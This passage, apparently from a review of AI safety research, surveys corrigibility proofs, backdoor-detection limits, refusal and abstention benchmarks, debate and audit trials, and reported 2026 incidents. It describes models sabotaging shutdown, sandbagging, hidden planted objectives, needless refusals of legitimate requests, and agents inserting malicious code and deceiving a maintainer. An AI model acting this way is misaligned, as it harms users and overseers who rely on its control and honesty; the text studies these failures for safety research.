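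The proof is simple because the agent gets most of its score for the behaviour the programmers want. But the agent asks for approval every time, so if asking counts as the fallback, the fallback rate is 100%. The truthfulness score also permits statements that are true but misleading, and Nayebi relies on the caution score to block those that would lead to irreversible outcomes. The fourth original condition, about agents that the agent builds, doesn't arise in a single step. In the multi-step version, any new agent inherits the same five utilities.

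A real agent would have to learn these utilities, and it would learn them imperfectly. For one step, the theorem bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact:

p(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_plan + 4ε_model).

Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned total score, and ε_plan is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible one. The Δs are the worst-case margins by which waiting, honesty and caution win. In the example, they are 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, on a total score that ranges from −20 to 12, the bound is 7/3 × 0.05, or about 12%. Increasing the weights would widen the margins but also multiply any error in the weighted utilities.

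The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a learned score that is nearly always accurate but badly wrong in one rare situation.

The bound becomes much weaker over many steps. The proof requires each margin to exceed the most that the agent could gain or lose later, so the agent must care very little about the future. Let γ be the value of a reward at the next step relative to the same reward now. The paper's appendix states that suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/3, but the caution weight must also be smaller than each of the three weights above it, which lowers the limit to below 1/9. The bound on failure then contains a factor that grows at least ninefold with every step and is more than 400 million for a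 ten-step task. For agents that care more about the future, the paper suggests capping the rewards but doesn't derive the resulting bound. So the theorem covers long tasks if the utilities and planning are perfect, but it guarantees almost nothing once they contain errors. The 2026 revision of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* acknowledges that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

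### Corrigible but harmful

Nayebi also proves, with two examples, that neither corrigibility nor benefit to humans implies the other. In the first, the agent's action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. A perfectly corrigible agent asks for approval, gets it and does harm. In the second, the action is worth slightly more than 0 and shutting down is worth 0. An agent that disables its off switch and acts is beneficial but not corrigible. A developer who shows that a model is corrigible has therefore shown only that people can stop it.

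To get from corrigibility to benefit, one has to assume something about the people. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is beneficial on average if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human asks.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect carrying on to be worse than shutting down.
- **Caution:** shutting down does no harm on average.

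The proof compares the agent with one that always shuts down. Whenever carrying on would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good. The agent therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down. Caution means that always shutting down is no worse than neutral, so the agent is no worse than neutral either.

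Caution requires the fallback to be safe. It excludes an agent that has made itself indispensable, for example by taking over a power grid that nobody else can now run. A vigilant human might leave such an agent on however badly it behaved. Vigilance is demanding because the human has to judge the agent's plans correctly every time. It also depends on both the human and the agent, so a model that is safe with one overseer may not be safe with another. Even together, the three conditions do not rule out all manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human lets it continue because the cure is worth so much.

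The ranked utilities guarantee obedience, so Nayebi can add vigilance and caution and conclude that the agent is beneficial in the one-step game. The corresponding result for many steps is nearly vacuous because, with learned utilities, its condition can hold only if every step brings the greatest possible benefit and the agent makes no errors.

### What no test can decide

A developer who can't prove that a model is corrigible has to rely on testing. Carey and Everitt define their conditions by how an agent behaves, partly so that people can test them without access to its inner workings. But evhub argued in the forum post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019) that verifying a behavioural property means testing every input, whereas a mechanistic property can be verified by inspecting the model. That would first require a mechanistic definition of corrigibility, which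 the post only partly sketches.

Inspection has limits too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* considers an agent whose values an attacker has overwritten, so that its code could now be anything. It proves that no procedure can take an arbitrary agent and environment and always decide correctly whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any computer program.
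2. Build an agent that runs the program step by step and does nothing else unless the program finishes. If it finishes, the agent disables its off switch.
3. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if the program finishes.
4. A procedure that could judge every agent could therefore work out whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

Nayebi extends the result to procedures that can use debate and similar methods of oversight. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents. Engineers can prove that, within their model, a shielded robot will stay safe forever, because they designed the robot and its shield with that proof in mind.

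A time limit removes the obstacle, because a tester can find out whether an agent violates corrigibility within, say, 100 steps by simulating those steps. There may still be too many cases to try. If the agent receives one of two possible inputs at each step, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible input sequences, so the tester has to take a sample.

Nayebi proves that a test based on sampling can run in a reasonable time without revealing the model's weights or its users' data. But the test returns "safe" whenever the estimated share of runs with a violation is below a quarter. An agent that disabled its off switch in one run out of ten would normally pass, although the theorem defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within the time limit. A tester can set a stricter threshold by using more runs, but no number of runs can show that the rate is zero. The test also doesn't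 cover what the agent does after the time limit. In a January 2026 talk on *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi concluded that developers should either restrict the kinds of agent they build or audit them repeatedly.

### Detecting a planted behaviour

Sampling is least useful against a model that behaves well on almost every input and badly on a few rare ones. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game between an attacker and a defender:

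1. The attacker chooses a normal model from some class of models, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the normal model with another from the same class. The new model must give a different answer on the trigger, but it may differ from the normal model on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal model with a random input, or the altered model with the trigger. The defender has the model's complete description and must work out which case it is.

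A defender who guesses wins half the time. The defender's job is easier than auditing a model before release, because the defender only has to judge the input at hand. An operator could use the defender's test to monitor a deployed model and switch to a fallback when the test flags an input.

The defender's success depends on the class of models. Suppose every model in the class predicts that a machine part will fail above some temperature, and the models differ only in that threshold. To change the answer at the trigger, the attacker has to move the threshold past it, which also changes the answer for every temperature in between. If ε is 0.1%, the attacker can do this only when the trigger falls among the 0.1% of inputs just above the threshold or the 0.1% just below it, so in nearly every game the attacker has no legal move.

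Richer classes give the attacker more freedom. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule predicts failure at a lower temperature and safety at a higher one. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time loses with a probability roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to the 50% that guessing would give. The defender repeatedly learns a new model from a small sample of the given model's answers, and raises the alarm if most of the new models disagree with the given model about the input. This works because the samples rarely include an altered answer.

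This strategy can take far too long to compute. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, there is also an efficient defence, and some classes, such as decision trees, permit an even faster one. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that leads to an answer. With random inputs, only one in 2^20, about one in a million, reaches any particular answer that lies 20 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 answers, at most 0.1% of inputs need 20 questions or more. If the attacker may change the answer for no more than one input in a trillion or so, the trigger must lie at least 20 questions deep in either the normal tree or the altered one. It is very unlikely to lie that deep in the normal tree, because so few inputs do. The defender can therefore count the questions and raise the alarm at 20.

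No such defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, which is broad enough to represent neural networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours escape every efficient test, even one that uses the model's full description and the input that triggers the behaviour. Under these assumptions, efficient tests therefore cannot reveal every incorrigible model that someone could build.

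### What developers can do about it

Developers don't have to deal with every possible model, and they choose how to build their own. The undecidability theorem concerns arbitrary agents, and the circuit theorem concerns an attacker who designed the model to defeat the test. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of model used in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obscure in a looser sense, since researchers already find neural networks hard to understand. A developer also has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit proof, the defender would win easily with one more piece of information about how the attacker built the model.

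The encouraging results also carry over imperfectly. Christiano and colleagues use the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. The trigger is then not random, because the bad behaviour arises from the training itself. A defence that learns new models might reproduce the fault, since a similar process created it. Counting a decision tree's questions is a more promising pattern, because it examines how the model reached its answer, but researchers have few other examples of this kind.

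A developer could also use only models from a class that people can check, as the designers of shields do, but nobody knows how to make a capable language model as a small decision tree. Nayebi's five utilities are also a restriction, but developers control what a trained model pursues only indirectly, through what they reward in training. To apply the corrigibility theorem, they would have to show that the model maximises those five utilities, which would again require a test.

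A defender can sometimes remove a fault without detecting it. Christiano and colleagues describe two results by Shafi Goldwasser and others. In one, the defender modifies a suspect model so that any backdoor stops working, if the model meets a smoothness condition. In the other, the defender uses a suspect model's answers to work out corrected ones that are accurate on average, for functions that are close to linear or polynomial. A developer with such a method could claim that either the model was sound to begin with or the repair has made it so, and could use the model without finding out which. So far the proofs cover only these restricted kinds of function, so a developer can't yet make that claim about a language model.

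## Experiments with agents and models that stop, ask or refuse

Nobody can yet prove that a large trained model either succeeds or fails safely, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. These experiments should report how often the system succeeds, how often it fails harmfully and how often it uses its fallback, but many report only one or two of these rates.

### Training with and without a shield

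*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) compares training with and without a shield in MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds. In one world, an agent has to reach a goal by crossing slippery tiles next to lava. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. The shield blocks any action after which the agent's risk of eventually falling in would be above a threshold even if it played as safely as possible from then on. The threshold was 1% in one version and 0.1% in another. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal fairly well but kept falling in throughout training.

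In the other world, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield allowed only actions that carried no risk of capture, whatever the opponent did. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent's reward stayed low and it kept getting caught. The shield improved task success as well as safety because the agent no longer had to learn about the opponent by getting caught.

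The paper presents these results as curves averaged over five training runs. It doesn't report how often the shield removed an action, so the fallback rate is unknown. The software generates the shield's model directly from the grid world, so the model is always correct. The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn behind a correct shield, but it doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong, as with the train on wet rails.

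### The price of staying within a limit

Constrained training has no shield, so the agent has to learn to keep its average cost below a limit, and it usually gives up some reward to do so. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for seven constrained methods and for PPO, a standard method that ignores costs. The tests used eight simulated robot tasks, such as moving between goals among hazards or walking under a low ceiling, at three levels of difficulty. A robot incurs costs when, for example, it touches a hazard or breaks a speed limit. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25.

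| Method | Safe on how many of the 24 task levels | Highest reward among the safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| PPOPID | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 |
| PPOCost | 12 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 6 | 1 |
| PPO (ignores costs) | 3 | 2 |

PPOLag was safe on almost every task level but seldom earned the most reward. P3O earned the most on a third of the levels and broke the safety limit on seven. The amount of reward lost to safety also varied by task. In one episode among hazards, a robot trained with CRPO avoided most of them and reached 31 goals, while a robot trained with PPO drove straight through them and reached 33. Tomilin and colleagues found that tightening PPOLag's limit from 25 to 15 reduced its reward much more than loosening the limit from 25 to 35 increased it.

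None of these methods has a fallback, so there is no fallback rate to report. "Safe" is also a weak description here, since a robot that has a cost of 24 in every episode qualifies. The table covers only finished policies. On a task that limits a walking humanoid's speed, P3O's final policy stayed within the limit, but its average cost during training was more than twice what the limit allowed. That would matter if training took place on a real robot.

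The benchmark also indicates how far to trust small experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±40% of the mean with three training runs per method and about ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar scores, so the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20.

### Robots that predict their own failure

A robot needs some warning that it is about to fail if it is to stop in time. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for robots controlled by a model that takes in camera images and written instructions. A small neural network reads the model's internal activity at each step and estimates the risk that the run will fail. The alarm sounds if the estimate crosses a threshold. The developers choose α, roughly the share of successful runs in which they would accept a false alarm, and use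 recordings of successful runs to set the threshold to match. This procedure does not limit the share of failures that the alarm misses.

The original alarm, SAFE, becomes unreliable when the scene or the wording of the instructions changes. SAFECAST therefore adds runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the network and set the threshold.

In a simulated test, a robot model called π0 succeeded in 1,546 of 2,406 runs. Both alarms caught practically all of the 860 failures, so they differed mainly in how often they sounded for no reason. The paper doesn't tabulate false alarms, but one can work them out from its F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right:

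| α | False alarms in successful runs, SAFE | False alarms in successful runs, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 58% |

The experiment recorded alarms without stopping the robot. If the robot had stopped at every SAFECAST alarm with α at 0.1, it would have stopped in about 44% of runs, succeeded in about 56%, and failed in almost none. Without these stops, it succeeded in 64% and failed in 36%. Whether stopping is better depends on whether the alarm comes early enough, whether stopping is safe, and what the failures are. The test counted any unfinished task as a failure, and most unfinished tasks harm nobody.

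Results on a real robot were much worse. With π0 and α at 0.1, the F1 score was 0.30, which implies that SAFECAST missed roughly two-thirds of the failures or more. Its average F1 over all settings was 0.54, while an alarm that always sounds would have scored 0.73. With a second model on the real robot, SAFECAST scored 0.81 against 0.77 for the constant alarm. A constant alarm would be useless because the robot would never finish anything, but F1 doesn't count the successful runs that an alarm correctly leaves alone. Anyone choosing an alarm therefore needs the rates of missed failures and false alarms separately.

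### Models that should say they don't know

A language model can fall back by saying that it doesn't know or by asking for more information. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have a definite answer and on more than 35,000 that don't. Some of these rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some lack a necessary fact. To make more of the last kind, the researchers deleted the information that came before the final question in standard mathematics and science problems.

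The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Pointing out the problem or answering only in part counted as abstaining. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Models seldom abstained when they should have answered, so the usual failure was a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The main results don't include an overall fallback rate. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with people 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

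Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, each with the model it was built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and the drop extended to mathematics and science, which they had been trained on. Giving s1.1 more time to reason made its answers to solvable problems more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the model often invented one and carried on.

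The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt that didn't appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward causes this. If training rewards only correct final answers, a guess might earn a reward but "I don't know" never does, so training doesn't encourage the model to abstain. Consistent with this, another family of models abstained less after the training stage that used such rewards. An instruction listing when to abstain helped, without causing many needless abstentions.

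These models all date from early 2025 or before, so their rates may not hold for current ones. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam and two other models with downloadable weights asked for clarification on 1.1% to 1.6% of 100,000 ordinary chat prompts. But this is only a fallback rate. It doesn't show how many of the prompts needed clarification, or whether the models asked about the right ones.

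### Refusing dangerous requests

Refusal is the fallback for requests that could help someone do harm. Developers used to train models either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues show how easily this fails in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The model refused the one that sounded suspicious and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

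OpenAI's alternative, safe completion, rewards the model for what its answer contains. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing. A bare refusal is safe, but with a helpfulness of, say, 0.1, it earns only 0.1. General advice that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so it earns 0.6. Training therefore discourages a model from refusing everything. The formula doesn't set a strict limit on harm, however, because an answer that slightly breaks the rules could score 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, and would then beat the fully safe advice.

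Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with safe completion. In the controlled comparison, safe completion made answers safer when a request could have had either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe when the purpose was plainly malicious. The remaining violations were less severe, and the answers were more helpful, though the helpfulness scores cover only answers that graders judged safe. Partial answers also make the fallback rate harder to measure, because someone has to decide whether general advice counts as success or as a polite refusal.

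Rates of needless refusal depend heavily on the prompts:

| Prompts | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Beam and two other open-weight models | 2.3% to 4.3% |
| XSTest, an older set of harmless prompts that look dangerous | Several recent models, including GPT-5 mini and Opus 5 | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| FalseReject, a newer and harder set | The same models | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| Legitimate biology research | Many companies' models | 20.0% on average |

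The first row includes some prompts that may deserve refusal. The XSTest and FalseReject figures come from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which also shows that refusal rates depend on the counting method. A search for common refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's rate at 32.8%, but a judge that assessed the whole response put it at 20.9%, because the model often apologised and then answered. For Anthropic's Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judge gave 11.5%. On another set of difficult harmless prompts, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so retraining the model would have addressed only about a quarter of these blocks and refusals.

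The biology figure is from *RefusalBench* (2026), in which three models refused more than half of the legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of them but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so it used its fallback more often where there was less reason to. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models in which safety scores and needless refusals had a rank correlation of 0.89. The models that were best at refusing dangerous requests also tended to refuse harmless ones most often, much as PPOLag stayed within its limits by giving up reward.

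Refusing is a safe failure only if the person can do without the answer. Suppose someone asks what to do for a friend who has taken an overdose, and a chatbot refuses because the question mentions illegal drugs. The friend could die because of the delay, yet a test of needless refusal would count this the same as a refusal to write a joke. *Blind Refusal* looks at a less urgent harm, in which models refuse to help people get round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Standard tests overlook these refusals because the requests do involve breaking a rule. None of these rates include what happened to the people refused, so they don't show how often refusing does harm. Better refusals might reduce this harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, tries to keep a model's refusals in place while adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

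### An image detector with a gap in its fallback

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built and deployed to spot AI-generated images. They had thought about the fallback when designing it, but still left a gap. Three detectors, one of them in three versions, produce five scores, each a probability that the image is AI-generated. A learned model made of decision trees combines these scores into a final probability.

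When a detector couldn't process an image, the first version of the system recorded a score of 0, which means "certainly real", so the failure counted as strong evidence that the image was real. Singh and colleagues changed the system to record a missing score instead. If all five scores were missing, it would report an error rather than a verdict. If one to four were missing, it would still give a probability, with a warning.

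The system classified 94.7% of 2,000 face images correctly, but only 50% of 80 screenshots, where always answering "real" would have scored 62.5%. No detector failed to return a score on any of these 2,080 images. The fallback rate was therefore zero, and the tests gave no information about how the system handled missing scores. To find out, Singh and colleagues prepared 14 inputs, most of them odd or damaged files. Nine produced all five scores. Three were unreadable and correctly led to an error. The other two gave these results:

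| Image | Missing scores | Remaining scores | Final probability of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 pixel | 4 of 5 | 0.02 | 0.9985 |
| 4,096 × 3 pixels | 3 of 5 | 0.28 and 0.22 | 0.9991 |

Every remaining score indicated a real image, but the system rated the image as almost certainly AI-generated. The error came from the decision trees, which send a missing score down a default branch. The training data had contained no missing scores, so the defaults were arbitrary, and most of them happened to lead towards "AI-generated". With all five scores missing, the combining model alone returned 0.9995.

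Deleting scores at random, a more conventional test, makes this problem look less serious because real breakdowns aren't random. When Singh and colleagues deleted half of the scores this way, the accuracy of a retrained version fell from 98% to 73%. But the three versions of one detector prepare images in the same way, so an image that breaks one breaks them all. All three had already failed together when a software fault on one type of computer made them fail on every image. The system based its verdicts on the other two detectors without any warning, and gave the same document a probability of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another.

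Each of the five scores can be present or missing, which makes 32 possible combinations. The designers had planned for two of these, all scores present and all scores missing, and had left the other 30 to the learned model. They remedy this with a fixed rule outside the model. The system gives no verdict unless at least two different detectors have returned scores, and if some scores are missing, it averages the rest. Under this rule, it declines to answer for the one-pixel image and gives the narrow strip 0.25, in line with the remaining scores. The rule needs no retraining and wouldn't have affected any of the 2,080 ordinary images.

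If none of the 2,080 ordinary images has a missing score, the rate of missing scores is below about 0.14% with 95% confidence, provided future images come from the same sources. A service that checks a million images a day could still get about 1,400 with missing scores, and far more if its users sent other kinds of file. The 14 prepared inputs show that reversed answers can happen, but not how often. They also include only the problems that Singh and colleagues thought of, and retraining the model on examples with missing scores would have the same limitation. The fixed rule at least specifies what the system does for all 32 combinations, including those nobody tried, although the detectors that still work may be wrong.

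## Experiments on exposing wrong answers and misaligned models

For both debate and auditing, the second branch of the guarantee is that somebody will find out if the answer is wrong or the model is misaligned. Researchers can test this by making the first branch false. They show a judge a wrong answer, or give investigators a model with a known flaw, and count how often the judge or the investigators notice.

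### Debaters who know something the judge doesn't

In a 2024 trial by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models debated a question about a story that they could read and quote from but the judge could not read. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker language models judged instead, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%. Every debate included one wrong answer, so debate failed to expose it 12% of the time with human judges and 24% of the time with model judges.

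Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. They compared debate with letting the judge answer alone, and with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy throughout. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. The results were mixed in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where the judges had the same material as the debaters.

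A judge who doesn't have the text may need only one well-chosen quotation, but a judge who has a whole program and can't follow it needs an explanation, and has to judge whether that explanation is good. Researchers want to use debate for jobs like checking large programs, so trials in which the debaters are more able than the judge are a better guide than trials in which they only have a text the judge lacks.

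The choice of baseline also affects how good debate looks. If an adviser has to defend whichever answer it is assigned, much of its advice is deliberately wrong, and debate can beat it easily. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recommends comparing debate with open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to support.

### Debaters who are simply more able

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge recognise correct answers, compared with an adviser or with the answer alone, and concluded that debate does help. It used programming tasks and visual puzzles in which the judge sees both the task and the proposed answer, so the debaters have no private information. The researchers could verify the answers to all the tasks, so they could score the judge. The paper presents the result as a narrow prerequisite for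 using debate in training. Success on such tasks doesn't show that judges would do as well on questions that nobody can verify.

The October 2026 trial in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. It recorded what the judges believed beforehand to avoid crediting debate with what they already knew. The table compares its results with those of Khan and colleagues.

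| What the judge lacked | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story | People | 60% | 88% |
| The story | Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |
| Expert knowledge | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Expert knowledge | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Expert knowledge | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The human judges' accuracy in the 2026 trial rose by 16 percentage points after debate, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. But a judge who ignored all prior opinions and picked one of the two debaters at random would be right half the time, which would account for nearly nine of those 16 points. After debate, judges still chose the wrong answer more than 40% of the time.

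The accuracy of judges who heard a single adviser barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. These judges started out more accurate than the debate group, so the final gap between the groups was only about nine points. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The p-value was 1.0, so the trial provides no good evidence that it did.

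The AI judges knew much more to begin with. In one setup, debate removed over a third of GPT-5.2's errors. It increased Claude Sonnet 4's errors by about 40%, though that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In most other settings, the AI judges gained little. A developer who wants to use a cheaper model as the judge would have to test that model, since debate may make a fairly good judge worse.

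Judges may also resist a correct answer because they already hold a strong opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. Debate moved people towards the truth more effectively than consultancy and led fewer of them to abandon a correct belief, but the effect depended on what they already believed and how strongly. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds reached 78.5%.

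None of these trials comes near the reliability that a safety guarantee would need. They show how often a wrong answer can survive with the debaters and judges researchers have used. They don't refute the theorems about debate, which assume that both sides play almost as well as possible.

### Audits of models with a planted flaw

To test an audit, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the automatic graders used in training, even where those graders were wrong. Three of the four teams of investigators had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

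Three successes in three attempts are encouraging but compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The three teams all examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about whether teams would find other flaws. An outside auditor who can only send prompts is in the same position as the fourth team.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It plants 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigates the models and can use various auditing tools. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide range of prompts for the suspect model.

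The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the flaw was trained into the model. Flaws from training on synthetic documents were easier to find than flaws from training on demonstrations of the behaviour, and more thorough training against confessing made both harder to find. An auditing method therefore has no single miss rate. A developer who wants to apply a measured rate to a real model has to argue that any flaw in it would resemble the planted ones, which is difficult when the flaw would have arisen unintentionally.

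Every AuditBench model has a flaw, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, included harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, but a model could hide that capability by sandbagging.

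One team prepared the models and another had to decide which were sandbagging. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when given a password, which proved that it had an ability it was not using. The first team could also design harmless models that were easy to mistake for sandbaggers, so the second team could not win by accusing every model.

The investigators could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. Training a model further on one correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which is useful for measuring what a model can do. But it sometimes raised the harmless models' scores too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also notes that its models are imperfect stand-ins. The researchers trained them directly to underperform, whereas the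 main worry is a model that works out for itself that it should do badly.

### Asking a model to shut down

Shutdown is the simplest test of corrigibility because anyone can see whether the model complied, though explaining a failure is harder. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of easy math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, although Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown.

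Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the model's sabotage of shutdown could be due to confusion. The model was told to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, but not which came first. When they added that shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models. The wording made a large difference, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda had found, but some models still interfered with shutdown, in the worst case 97% of the time.

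Both explanations can be right, for different models and prompts. If clearer wording stops the behaviour, that is evidence against a settled drive for self-preservation. But the claim that the model shuts down whenever someone asks is still false, because users will write unclear instructions too.

A single artificial task is also a narrow basis for either conclusion. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn any record of an agent at work into a shutdown test by inserting a shutdown request partway through and recording what the agent does next. The experiments covered seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six shutdown scenarios and ten points of interruption, giving up to 9,000 combinations per model.

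No model complied fully in all the scenarios. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with downloadable weights, had the highest rate of resistance, 11.7% on one collection of command-line tasks. The rates varied a lot between models and settings, so a model that complies in one kind of work may not comply in another. The third collection came from real conversations between developers and their AI assistants. Outside judges found tests based on these conversations much harder to recognise as tests, which should make the results a better guide to ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues consider models' ability to recognise tests a weakness of earlier shutdown evaluations.

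### The Mythos 5 incidents

In July 2026, AISI's cybersecurity exercises revealed misaligned behaviour that they were not designed to measure. In these exercises, an AI agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs, and in ten of these an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

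In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for this exercise could be from about 10% to 36%. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. Some of the exercises had a configuration error that made them seem impossible to solve within the rules. This may have encouraged the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, since some agents did the same when they had everything they needed.

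AISI discovered the unsanctioned actions partly by luck. They began on 25 July, and its security team noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a monitor to watch the evaluation while it ran.

Anthropic found four separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, one of them also involving Mythos 5. The models had internet access by mistake, though they had been told they had none. In the Mythos 5 case, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Anthropic discovered all four incidents only afterwards. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three and missed one from January 2026, which staff came across in August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found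 no others as severe.

Anthropic's audits of these models before release did not reveal misalignment this serious. The audits had never included an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. The auditors would have had to think of such a situation first, whereas investigators in the planted-flaw experiments know that there is something to find and roughly what would count.

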